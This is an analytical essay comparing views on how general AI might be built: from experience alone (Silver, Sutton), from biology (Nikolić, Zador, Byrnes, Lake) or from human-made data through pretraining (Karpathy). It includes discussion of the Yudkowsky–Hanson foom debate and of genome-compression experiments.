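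In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument from games to human thought. An AI that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events using spirits, one that learned 1,000 years ago using God, and one that learned 300 years ago using Newton's laws. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world. A machine trained only on human thought may similarly inherit today's mistakes.

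The example is good evidence that a machine needs some way to test what it has learned, but not that it could do without human knowledge, because the physicists who went beyond Newton had studied Newton first. Javed similarly described scientific breakthroughs to Sequoia Capital as the work of someone who absorbs what is already known and then uses experience to form new concepts.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

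Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about whether one AI system could quickly outgrow the rest of the world, an event they call "foom". Hanson expected progress to depend on knowledge and specialised components that many firms would build up gradually. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter far more. When DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, he took it as evidence for his side.

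In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky points out that people had built up knowledge of Go over centuries and taught it to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge and played better than humans after three days of training. It was also simpler than its predecessor, and a single laboratory had built it without needing components from a large market of suppliers. If the need for accumulated knowledge kept AI progress slow, it should have done so in Go.

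He grants that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but says that human players also had all the information they needed and still took centuries to develop their skill. He argues that anyone defending Hanson's position must now assume that the wider world contains facts that even a very fast learner cannot pick up quickly.

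Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people. Computers are far better than humans at sorting lists and fitting statistical trends, for example, and both abilities are useful in many fields. Yet these tools together had not come close to general intelligence. AlphaGo Zero added one more, which is little evidence of how many are still missing. In Hanson's view, programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and a system that can do almost everything will need many such combinations. He compared general AI to a national economy and a Go program to a single product. One invention can transform a product, but a nation's economy grows more steadily because it depends on many inventions.

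Yudkowsky's argument shows that how long people took to learn something is a poor guide to how long a machine will take. It also shows that a machine can do without centuries of human theory when the rules contain everything it needs and it can play millions of games. Human knowledge still had some value even in Go, since amateurs recognise the ring-shaped groups that confuse self-taught programs. Outside games, many facts do not follow from any known rules. A fast learner cannot work out whether a new drug is safe just by thinking, and a trial takes as long as the patients' bodies take to respond. In such cases, the assumption that Yudkowsky presents as a last resort for Hanson is quite plausible.

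Hanson is right that one narrow system cannot show how complex a broad one must be. His claim that breadth requires complicated combinations of many tools was weaker, because it relied largely on experience with hand-written software. Language models have since provided evidence against it. As Silver and Sutton note, a single model can write poetry, solve physics problems and diagnose medical issues. Such a model gains most of its breadth from one training method, but it learns from an enormous amount of human writing, so it doesn't support Yudkowsky's view of accumulated knowledge either. Hanson also estimated from past rates of progress that human-level AI might take centuries, which looks far too long in 2026.

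### Reward and experience

AlphaGo Zero learned only one game, so the case for general intelligence needs a reason to expect many abilities from the same kind of learning. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that a simple goal can require many abilities in a complex environment. A squirrel that only wants food still has to recognise nuts, climb trees, remember where it buried its supplies and keep them from rivals. A machine that becomes good enough at maximising one reward would have to acquire abilities like these, so nobody would need to build them in separately.

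This makes the environment very important. AlphaZero also had a single goal, and it rediscovered the standard chess openings in pursuing it. But it learned only about chess, because winning required nothing else. An environment meant to produce general intelligence has to be rich enough that no narrow set of tricks will earn the reward.

The 2021 paper gave no guarantee of how much experience a learner would need, and the amount could be enormous. Suppose a maze has 20 junctions in a row with three corridors at each, and only one route leads to a reward. A learner choosing corridors at random will take about 3.5 billion attempts, on average, to find it. At one attempt per second, that would take 110 years, and until then the learner would have nothing to learn from. Self-play, in which a program plays against a copy of itself, largely avoids this problem. Every game of Go ends with a win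 for one of the copies, so even two beginners making random moves get a useful signal, and each always has an opponent at its own level. Most tasks outside games provide neither such a signal nor such an opponent.

The hypothesis also does not rule out guidance. Silver and Sutton explain that the environment may include people and that the reward may come from human feedback. They give the example of a dog, which learns entirely from experience, including experience with people. One can therefore believe both that reward is enough and that a machine will need human teachers.

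Their own proposal reduces human guidance without removing it. They object to training in which an expert judges an answer before anyone has tried it, because the machine then can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They prefer "grounded rewards", which measure the results of the machine's action. For example, someone who eats a cake and reports that it tasted good provides a grounded reward, but an expert who approves the recipe after only reading it does not.

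People would still set the goals. A user might ask a health assistant to improve her fitness, and a neural network would turn that goal into a reward based on her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If she was unhappy with the results, her feedback would change how the network combined these measurements. In this way, a small amount of human data could direct a large amount of independent learning.

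Their main example of the change is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated another 100 million by working with a system that checks proofs. Its own proofs outnumbered the human ones by a thousand to one, but it had human examples to start from. Formal mathematics also resembles Go in that both have exact rules, as Sutton pointed out to Sequoia Capital, so a program can calculate what each step will lead to.

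Silver and Sutton admitted that earlier game-playing programs did not progress from closed problems to open-ended ones. They gave two reasons for expecting this to change: new AI agents could operate computers as people do, and reinforcement learning had begun to work on open-ended reasoning. But the agents and much of the reasoning research depended on language models, which had first learned from human text. These developments are therefore better evidence for adding experience to human data than for replacing human data with experience.

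Silver and Sutton also mention that an AI-designed drug would still need real-world trials, and they welcome this delay because it may slow AI's self-improvement. The delay is also a problem for their own approach, which depends on large amounts of experience.

Sutton objects to relying on human examples for reasons besides the shortage of data. He told Sequoia that no animal learns by copying correct answers, because nobody can show it how to move its muscles. A child who hears the word "Paris" learns how it should sound but has to discover how to move her tongue to say it. In 2025, Sutton had also told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models lack a goal in the outside world. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy replied that pretraining does for them some of what evolution did for animals.

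Sutton's interviewers at Sequoia objected that squirrels cannot prove theorems, and that people can because school gives them 10,000 years of accumulated knowledge. He answered that humans differ from other animals only in degree, though he accepted that language and culture give humans large advantages. This does not fully meet the objection, because if much of the difference between a squirrel and a mathematician comes from culture, a machine without access to human culture would have to develop a substitute.

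### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver is now testing a stricter version of the view than the one he published with Sutton. Fortune reported in January 2026 that he had left DeepMind to start a London company called Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* gives his aim as an "endlessly learning superintelligence", meaning an AI that surpasses humans in every important respect. According to Huang and Lin, it will use no pretraining or imitation. It is supposed to learn everything from basic movement to science through its own actions, "in a world built to teach it".

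The company has plenty of money for the attempt. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round any European startup had raised. Sovereign AI (2026), a British state fund, invested alongside the British Business Bank and offers the company access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company chose Google Cloud in June to provide its computing infrastructure.

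The company still had no product in September, when it was ten months old (Constantin, 2026, *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*). The funding shows that investors take the idea seriously, but it is not evidence that the idea works. Sequoia co-led the round, so it has an interest in presenting the plan favourably, although Huang and Lin acknowledge that the timeline is uncertain.

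Because the plan removes human data, it depends more on the simulated world. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that works out the laws of physics for itself. In a simulation, however, it could discover only the laws that the programmers had put there, though recovering them without being told would be impressive. To find laws that nobody knows, the machine would have to experiment on the real world, where experience comes much more slowly. Similarly, machines in a simulation might invent a language of their own, but they could not learn English unless the simulation contained some English.

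Sutton is sceptical of simulated worlds. He and Javed told Sequoia Capital that the real world is vastly more complex than any simulation, which will leave out details such as the wear in a robot's motors or what other people are thinking. Javed argued that engineers who train self-driving cars in simulation have to keep correcting the simulation against real roads, so people remain part of the learning process. He and Sutton want the machine to build its own model of the world and correct that model whenever a prediction fails.

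Sutton said he knew of no AI system that had learned such a model and then planned with it, but he allowed that there might be one. MuZero has done so, at least for games. Javed's narrower claim, that no system has done this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is easier to defend. MuZero planned one move at a time, whereas a person can plan a flight to another city without thinking about each step through the airport.

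Oak Lab's more immediate problem is that neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn from one new experience at a time. Engineers usually avoid this by training on large batches of examples and then freezing the network's weights before people use it. Sutton and Javed instead want the system to learn a separate learning speed for each weight, so that most weights barely change after any one experience. They would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety a network starts with. Sutton hopes to have much better methods within a couple of years.

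Javed would expose such a machine to human culture as part of its experience, much as a child encounters it. Ineffable's investors describe a system with no human data, so success at Oak Lab would not show that Silver's stricter plan can work.

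## The view that biology must supply the guidance

Sutton and Silver expect that people will write good learning methods and that machines will use them to find the knowledge. The neuroscientist Danko Nikolić thinks the learning methods are the hard part, and he doubts that engineers can write learning rules as good as the ones animals inherit. Other researchers look to biology for different things. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador points to the wiring animals have at birth, and the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake points to an infant's early grasp of objects, people and causes.

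### Nikolić's levels of adaptation

In *Practopoiesis*, Nikolić (2014) describes a living thing as a stack of adaptive mechanisms, each of which builds or adjusts the one above it. Genes build a nervous system, for example, and the nervous system produces behaviour. Each mechanism needs its own feedback from the environment. A cold season can change the activity of an animal's genes so that it grows thicker fur, while a brief cold spell only makes it look for shelter.

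He calls each step from general knowledge to more specific knowledge a traverse. A thermostat has one traverse, and its general knowledge might be the rule "heating = (target − temperature) / 3". In a room at 35 degrees with a target of 20, the rule gives −5, which is specific knowledge about what to do now. The thermostat cannot improve the rule. A neural network in training has two traverses, because a learning algorithm sets the weights and the weights then determine the response to each input.

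On this theory, animals have a third traverse between those two. The brain uses general knowledge from long-term memory to reorganise itself for its current situation, a process Nikolić calls anapoiesis. A hedgehog that leaves its shelter, crosses open ground and enters a wood needs new expectations every few steps, and it can rebuild them from memory faster than it could relearn them. Evolution adds a fourth traverse, but only for the species as a whole.

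| System | What adjusts what | Traverses |
|---|---|---|
| Book | It stores knowledge but adjusts nothing | 0 |
| Thermostat or ordinary computer | A fixed rule sets the response | 1 |
| Neural network in training | A learning algorithm sets the weights, and the weights set the response | 2 |
| Animal | Inborn learning rules shape long-term memory, memory reorganises the network, and the network produces behaviour | 3 |
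| Species | Evolution changes the genes, and the rest follows as in an animal | 4 |

Speed and memory don't count on this scale. In a shorter essay with the same title, Nikolić (2014) ranks a domestic cat above any AI system of the time. In *Only T3-AI can reach human-level intelligence*, Nikolić (2015) calculates that only a system with three traverses could cope with the variety of an adult's life.

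The Wisconsin card-sorting test, used in psychology, illustrates what the extra traverse is for. A person sorts cards by colour, shape or number of items, hears only "correct" or "wrong", and has to notice when the rule changes without warning. A network with two traverses can do this if a programmer has already supplied the three rules, because it only has to switch between them. Nikolić imagines a harder version with rules that nobody would guess, such as matching green cards to red ones. A two-traverse network could learn one such rule but would tend to lose it while learning the next. A person learns each rule slowly but keeps it and can later return to it at once.

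### The argument for transferring evolution's rules

From this theory, Nikolić (2015), in *Machines that Dream*, argues that general AI needs help from biology:

1. Engineers cannot understand the brain's learning rules well enough to write them.
2. A computer cannot find such rules by trying random ones, because the search would take too much computation.
3. Evolution has already found the rules and stored them in genomes.
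4. The rules must therefore pass from living things to machines.

Nikolić's evidence about engineers comes from genetics and mathematics. Biologists mostly cannot predict how changing one letter of an animal's DNA will affect its behaviour. Even a single equation can give results that are impossible to predict without computing them. For example, one rule replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). Applying it ten times to 0.300 gives about 0.04, but applying it ten times to 0.301 gives about 0.62. The brain may involve thousands or even billions of interacting equations, so he sees little hope of understanding it in enough detail to engineer it.

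But the equation is a weak example, because anyone can write it down and run it. Engineers can build things whose behaviour they cannot predict. DeepMind's engineers wrote AlphaZero's learning rule without knowing which chess openings it would discover. Engineers would need to understand the brain's rules only if general intelligence requires rules as complicated as the brain's, which Nikolić assumes but does not show. His own plan also starts with a few fairly simple algorithms that people would write and machines would use to create more complicated ones.

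The claim about random search is more plausible, though its strength depends on how much of evolution a computer would have to repeat. But Nikolić treats human design and random search as the only alternatives to his method. Ordinary neural network training is a third option, because it calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the error instead of trying changes at random. Engineers can use similar methods to search for learning rules.

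Evolution produced brains that learn well, but they may be just one of many solutions. An animal's learning rules also help it eat, mate and escape predators, and a machine may not need all of those rules.

Someone can accept the first three steps and still reject the conclusion. In his longer paper, Nikolić traces all biological knowledge back to one basic rule, that a species benefits from small random changes. Evolution had no teacher and got everything else from the environment. A machine could in principle do the same, so his case for biology depends on how hard it would be to repeat the process. This makes the claim about search the most important of the four.

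The same problem affects Nikolić's claim that intelligence cannot make itself rapidly smarter by its own efforts. In *AI-Kindergarten*, Nikolić (2016) compares such an "intelligence explosion" to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that an intelligent system has to learn from its environment and cannot know in advance what it will learn, so no new algorithm can remove the time that learning takes.

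Nikolić is right that some lessons take time, as with the drug trial. However, a better algorithm can learn more from the same experience, and improvement can be very fast where experience can be generated as quickly as it was for AlphaZero. Nikolić could answer that the rules of chess were the environment AlphaZero learned from, but that would mean the environment need not contain any biology.

### AI-Kindergarten

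In Nikolić's method of transfer, human trainers show a machine which behaviour they want in which situations, and the machine searches for learning rules that produce it. These rules, rather than copied DNA, make up its "machine genome". The trainers don't have to know the rules, because they only have to demonstrate and recognise good behaviour. Biology and psychology supply the order of the lessons, which would follow both the development of a child and the evolution of the species. The machine would also need periods of heavy computation, which Nikolić calls dreaming, to combine what it had learned from different lessons.

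Nikolić compares the process to breeding dogs from wolves, except that the breeders would start with something like bacteria. He hoped to speed up evolution by a factor of millions. He points out that schools pass on in a few years what civilisation took about 20,000 years to develop.

The comparison with schools overlooks that a pupil already has a human genome, whereas the machine would have to infer an equivalent from its trainers' behaviour. That behaviour reflects genes, upbringing and culture together, and many sets of learning rules could produce it. A machine might satisfy its trainers in every lesson and still learn badly in a situation they never tried. Human feedback is also slow. A trainer who judged one action per second for eight hours a day would need almost a year to make 10 million judgements, which is less than half the number of games in AlphaZero's Go training.

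In a later interview, *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research. Q&A with Danko Nikolić*, he reports that his company Robots Go Mental has built one mechanism for adjusting learning algorithms over time. He now expects the missing level to come from "stateful gates", which would temporarily rewire a network for about a second. He thinks these would remove the need for huge amounts of training data. He gives no test results in the interview, and he has a commercial interest in the technology.

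### Does today's AI still lack a level?

In 2016, Nikolić illustrated the limits of AI with an unrealistic picture that people could easily recognize as a car. They could also see it as a table with two chairs, and could see a truck or a train in similar pictures. He wrote that a child who had played with a single toy car would see the car at once, but that an AI trained only on photographs of real cars would be "hopeless".

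This has aged badly as a forecast about AI in general. Models that accept images can now recognise objects in sketches, cartoons and toys, and can often find a second interpretation when asked. But Nikolić made an exception for systems trained on pictures of the relevant kind, and today's models have learned from enormous numbers of drawings as well as photographs. Their success therefore does not show how a network trained only on photographs would do. It does suggest that engineers can get around the limitation with broader training, without adding a level.

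The child still needs far fewer examples, but counting only the one toy car exaggerates her advantage. By the time she plays with it, she has spent thousands of hours looking at and handling other objects.

Language models raise a harder problem for the count of levels. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, yet it can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text it receives from the user. Someone could invent a card-sorting rule, describe a dozen correctly sorted cards, and ask the model to sort the next one. If learning within a prompt counts as a level, the model has three traverses. Training sets the weights, the weights and the prompt create a temporary state that suits the task, and this state produces the answer.

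Nikolić sets three conditions for a separate level. Its parts must detect when to act and then do so, it must build or adjust the level above, and it must get its own feedback from the environment. A conversation provides feedback whenever the user corrects an answer, but it is less clear whether the other two conditions are met. Nikolić has in mind physical structures that can go on working by themselves once built, whereas a model's temporary state consists of the same kind of network activity as its answers. In the later interview, he still gives today's AI only two levels.

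Whichever count is right, learning within a prompt does much of what Nikolić assigned to anapoiesis, since it uses general knowledge to prepare for a particular situation. The procedure developed during training, without an engineer writing it out or anyone extracting it from a genome, although the training used mostly text that people wrote. Unless someone trains the model further or stores notes for it, however, it loses what it learned, such as the new card game, by the next conversation. A person who learns the game remembers it. Nikolić therefore identified a real difference between brains and current AI, but it lies more in lasting memory than in quick adaptation.

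### Zador and the genomic bottleneck

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) looks for guidance in what animals can do before they have had time to learn. Spiders can hunt from birth, and colts can walk within hours. Deer mice provide stronger evidence that such abilities are inborn, because closely related species dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and owes little to clever learning algorithms.

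Natural selection favours inborn skill when all else is equal. Suppose two species are alike except that one has 98 percent of its adult ability at birth, while the other starts with 50 percent and needs a month to catch up. The first will outcompete the second, because more of its young survive and they can reproduce sooner. Learning is worth the delay when genes could not encode the answer in advance. A fruit-eating animal may be born with a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

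Inborn structure can also make learning easier. When a young rat first explores outside its nest, its brain maps the area with cells that each become active in a particular place. The rat inherits the tendency to make these maps and learns the places on them.

Zador uses inheritance to explain why machines seem to learn much less efficiently than children. One system for answering questions about pictures trained on more than 10 million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to get as many answers. But the machine's training has to replace evolution as well as childhood, because the machine doesn't inherit the results of evolution as a child does. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe this training about as well as the usual term, "supervised learning".

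This explanation gives engineers an alternative to copying animals. If training can do some of what evolution did, they may be able to use data and computing power to make up for what a machine does not inherit.

Zador doubts that AI research can go far without copying brains. He considers human intelligence specialised rather than general, and thinks only a machine with a brain-like structure could match it. In his analogy, a plane flies faster and farther than a bird but cannot dive into water to catch a fish. He also wrote that neural networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language and reasoning. Language models have since overturned that part of his case without much further copying from brains. His examples of physical skill, such as building a nest or stalking prey, have held up better.

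Zador's other main argument concerns the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries 2 bits of information:

3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits

That is about 750 megabytes. Zador puts the human brain at roughly 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total. Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes about 37 bits, because 2^37 is slightly more than 10^11. A complete wiring diagram would therefore need

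10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome could hold, even if it contained nothing else. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. The bottleneck does not apply to very small brains. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and its genome has ample room to list every connection between them.

Human genes must instead encode rules for wiring the brain. Rules can be very short, since "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Zador's other example is an instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible, given the rules of the game. That is nearly as short, but following it takes a huge amount of learning. We therefore cannot tell from the calculation whether the genome mostly describes finished skills or a good learner.

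### Fitting a skill into a small genome

Zador and his colleagues later tested whether a short set of rules could encode a complete skill. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), they used a large neural network to perform a task and a much smaller one as its genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of zeros and ones. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so the researchers could generate the large network by running the small one on every pair.

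They trained the large network briefly, adjusted the small network to approximate the new connections, and used the small network to generate the next large one. They repeated this cycle 500 times for handwritten digit recognition, then measured how well a newly generated network did "at birth", before any training of its own.

| Task | Compression | Performance at birth | Performance after ordinary training |
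|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Small colour pictures in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |

Random guessing would score 10 percent in each case. At 322-fold compression, fewer than 2,000 numbers replaced about 636,000. The method also worked in the video game BeamRider, where networks compressed about 3,500-fold still played almost perfectly at birth.

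In another task, a simulated cheetah had to run forward as fast as possible. With ordinary training, the cheetah often moved in odd ways, such as sliding on its back, but with the compressed networks it ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. The small genome was apparently too small to encode tricks that worked only in one setting.

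Zador suggested that inborn wiring lets animals learn quickly, but the results on this point were less favourable. The compressed picture networks started with an advantage but improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. Rules from the handwritten digits slightly slowed a network that was learning to recognise clothes, while rules from the colour pictures helped with photographs of house numbers as much as copying all the original connections did.

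Such strong compression is less surprising because neural networks contain a lot of redundancy. Shuvaev and colleagues note that a standard method can remove 90 percent of a network's connections with little loss of accuracy. Their compression factors are also far below the 600,000 that a human brain would require.

Unlike biology, the procedure passes what the large network learns back into the genome, as if a mouse could pass on its memories through its DNA. The researchers chose this shortcut because natural selection is slow and inefficient. The shortcut is an advantage for an engineer, and it counts against Nikolić's conclusion because the artificial genomes came from training on a task and contained nothing from an animal's DNA. Machines can therefore build up an inheritance of their own, at least for simple tasks where someone has provided a clear measure of success.

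### Objects, agents and causes

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake and his colleagues are more specific about what a learner should know from the start. They draw on studies of infants, who expect objects to keep existing when out of sight and treat people as having goals. They argue that machines need similar concepts and the ability to build causal models, which explain why something happened and predict what would have happened otherwise. A network could learn to recognise pictures of collapsed towers without learning that pulling out the bottom block makes a tower fall.

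Concepts like these would help to explain how people learn so much from so little. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar written character, people can usually recognise it in someone else's handwriting and write it themselves, partly because they think of it as a series of pen strokes. Similarly, a child who knows what wheels do can find a car in a crude picture by looking for parts that could be wheels.

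The proposal does not require these concepts to be inborn, and infants might learn some of them in their first months. Whether they are inborn does matter for the argument about biology, because if a baby learns by watching objects that they persist, a machine might learn the same thing from video. Engineers could then use biology to identify what a young learner needs to know, without having to take the knowledge itself from biology. Marcus's argument that AlphaZero benefited from built-in structure also does not show that biology must supply the guidance, since useful structure need not come from an animal.

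### Byrnes and the learning brain

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, accepts that animals have many inborn behaviours but thinks that a small part of the brain produces them. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the human brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch, meaning that its signals are useless at first and become useful only through learning within a lifetime. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, supplies drives and ready-made reactions. For instance, a mouse's brainstem has a circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run away. His view is therefore consistent with a colt walking soon after birth.

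Learning from scratch still requires considerable inborn structure. Genes specify the learning algorithms, the broad layout of the network, and settings that may vary between areas. Byrnes compares this to a convolutional network, which has a built-in design but begins with random weights.

The inborn part can also guide learning without containing the finished skill. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise a good song but cannot produce one. The bird tries out sounds, and the brainstem's response to each serves as a reward that trains the learning part of the brain until the bird can sing.

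New maps of the mouse brain fit this division. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, a review not yet peer-reviewed, Chen and Macosko (2026) report that the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, while deep regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types. They infer that the learning regions grow by repeating the same units, which takes little extra genetic information. This could explain how our ancestors' cortex doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees in only 6 million years.

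The deep regions need more variety because each inborn behaviour poses its own problem. To swallow, an animal has to move dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinate them with its breathing. Chen and Macosko compare these regions to AlphaZero's reward for winning, except that an animal's rewards have to cover hunger, pain, loneliness and much else.

Cell types are only indirect evidence, since genes could still connect a few types of neuron in a precise pattern. Neuroscientists who doubt Byrnes's view point out that some cells in the visual cortex respond to lines at particular angles even in animals that have never seen anything. But waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open, and the cortex may learn from them. Blocking the waves disrupts the cortex's development, which supports this explanation. If the explanation is correct, evolution provides the cortex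 with training data as well as a learning algorithm.

The genomic bottleneck also fits Byrnes's view. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the cortex as starting out "a bit like an uninitialized neural network", and genes could specify such a network with little information and leave the details to experience. But the genome's small size does not prove that humans are born knowing almost nothing. Its 750 megabytes would hold more than 100 million words of plain text. Much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, yet even a small share could describe a large number of inborn behaviours. A larger genome also does not imply more inborn knowledge. As Zador notes, the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours.

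If Byrnes is right, engineers need much less from biology than Nikolić thinks. They might understand the cortex's learning method well enough to program it, or use a different method that works as well, and they would not need to copy a mouse's fear of birds. They might still have to imitate some inborn drives, because these affect what a young animal pays attention to and therefore what it learns. For example, monkeys raised without seeing faces prefer them the first time they see them. Nobody has yet identified all the drives that direct a child's learning.

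## The view that human-made data is the guidance

Zador observed that a machine's training has to replace evolution as well as childhood. Many AI researchers think human writing can provide much of what is needed. The people who wrote it had evolved brains and drew on what their cultures had learned, so a machine that learns to predict their words acquires some of what evolution and culture produced, without anyone having to decode a genome. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has given one of the best-known accounts of why this works.

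### What a model picks up from text

During pretraining, a language model takes part of a text as input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the token that does come next in the text a little more probable. If the model gave that token a probability of p, its error is −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit, and one in a thousand gives about 10 bits.

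A model first reduces its prediction error by learning spelling and common phrases. After that, it can improve only by learning what led the writer to choose one word over another. Sometimes this is a fact, such as the name of Kenya's capital, and sometimes it is a concept. For example, someone who writes that a glass fell onto a stone floor will probably mention broken pieces next. The text also contains worked reasoning. A textbook that has reached the line 3x + 5 = 20 continues with 3x = 15, and a model that has learned to subtract the same number from both sides can predict the corresponding line in new problems.

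Text also reflects people's goals. A character who has missed the last train will probably look for a taxi or a hotel, and a model that predicts this has learned something about what people want and how they try to get it. This does not mean the model has those goals itself.

A model could also reduce its error by memorising its training text, but there is far too much text to memorise all of it. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Patel calculated that the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, has room for only about 0.07 bits per token. Training therefore favours patterns that help with many texts over the exact wording of any one of them. Karpathy called what the model retains a "hazy recollection" of the documents.

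It is still a large inheritance by biological standards. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 190 times what the human genome could hold. Pretraining can therefore pass on millions of individual facts, which the genome has little room for.

### How pretraining narrows the later search

While working on Universe, an early OpenAI project, Karpathy tried to train an agent without pretraining to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. An agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never completes a task, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. He now thinks the attempt came far too early. Developers train such agents today, but they start from a language model.

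A rough calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a problem takes ten steps to solve, each step is 20 tokens long, and the machine chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. There are 100,000^20, or 10^100, possible strings of that length. Many of them may express the same correct step, so suppose that 10^20 are acceptable. A machine that picks tokens at random then writes an acceptable step with probability

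10^20 / 10^100 = 10^-80

and ten in a row with probability (10^-80)^10, or 10^-800. If a pretrained model proposes an acceptable step 80 percent of the time, its chance of completing the solution is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107

or about one in nine.

| Chance that each step is acceptable | Chance of a complete solution | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-80 (random tokens) | 10^-800 | 10^800 |
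| 10% | 10^-10 | 10 billion |
| 50% | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 80% | 11% | about 9 |
| 95% | 60% | fewer than 2 |

Reinforcement learning can take over from there. Each complete solution earns a reward, and training makes the steps that led to it more probable. A model whose accuracy per step rises from 80 to 95 percent goes from solving one problem in nine to solving most of them. The pretrained model only has to succeed often enough at the start to give training some solutions to reward. At 10 percent per step, it would probably never start improving.

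All the numbers in this example are invented. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, that one bad step ruins the solution, and that the machine gets feedback only at the end. Real models sometimes detect a mistake and start again, which improves their chances. With feedback after every step, the random machine would need far fewer attempts, because it could keep each correct step and search for the next. But it would still need about 10^81, so pretraining would keep its advantage under any plausible change to the figures.

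The comparison is less fair to Silver's approach. A self-taught machine could start with tasks that random actions sometimes solve and move on to harder ones, rather than begin with ten-step problems written in English. AlphaGo Zero likewise began with random moves and still got a result from every game. Human text makes early success likely, but a well-ordered series of tasks might do so too, if anyone can build one outside games.

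### Karpathy and Sutton on imitation

Karpathy's October 2025 essay *Animals vs Ghosts* responds to an interview Sutton had recently given. Like Zador, Karpathy stresses how much animals inherit from evolution. In his view, engineers are not going to rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on data from the internet. He calls pretraining "our crappy evolution", meaning a crude but practical way to avoid starting from scratch, and says reinforcement learning can come later. He does not claim that pretraining resembles the way animals learn.

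He expects this process to produce a different kind of intelligence from an animal's. He calls language models ghosts because they come from imitating documents. They can discuss almost anything people have written about, but he told Patel that agents are not very good at tasks unlike anything on the internet. He would like to make the models a little more like animals over time.

Patel objected that evolution gives an animal a method for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy answered that pretraining does both, because a model memorises facts but also develops general procedures, including the ability to learn from examples in its prompt. He suspects the facts get in the way, because the model relies on them when it should be thinking. He wants researchers to find ways to remove much of the knowledge while keeping what he calls the "cognitive core".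 His view is fairly close to Sutton's, who also expects stored human knowledge to become a hindrance.

In *Richard Sutton* (2025), Patel suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior to start from, but Sutton disagreed. Sutton argued that prior knowledge is an initial guess about the truth, so there must be a truth to guess at. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward, but a language model has nothing comparable to define what it should have said. He also distinguished predicting what a person would say from predicting what will happen, and counted only the second as modeling the world.

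The argument about priors holds for a model trained only to imitate, but it is much weaker once the model is given a goal. A person who has read about Nairobi with no plan to go there will still find her way around more easily if she has to visit. Similarly, training a model to predict text can raise its chance of solving a problem, even though it was not trained to solve problems. Patel made a related point, that language models had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, and that a machine has to discover how the physical world behaves.

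His distinction between people's words and real events is also less sharp than he suggests, because people often write down what happened. A model that predicts laboratory reports accurately must have learned something about how experiments turn out. But it has learned only about the kinds of experiments that people have run and described, and it cannot run its own while training on the reports.

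Sutton bases his claim that imitation is not a basic form of learning on how animals and infants learn. Patel answered with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic involves making the bait, finding the animal and preparing the meat safely. Nobody could work all this out alone, so young hunters have to copy their elders, perhaps with small improvements. Sutton accepted this account but called such learning "a small thing on top" of trial and error and prediction. He thinks understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

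The dispute is partly about what each man wants to build. Sutton looks for the principles that people and squirrels share, while Karpathy says he wants to make useful things. A machine could be very useful for writing software and still be unable to do much of what a squirrel can.

Sutton warns that researchers become attached to human knowledge. That is a prediction about how they will behave, and companies that keep adding more reinforcement learning to their language models are at least trying to avoid this mistake.

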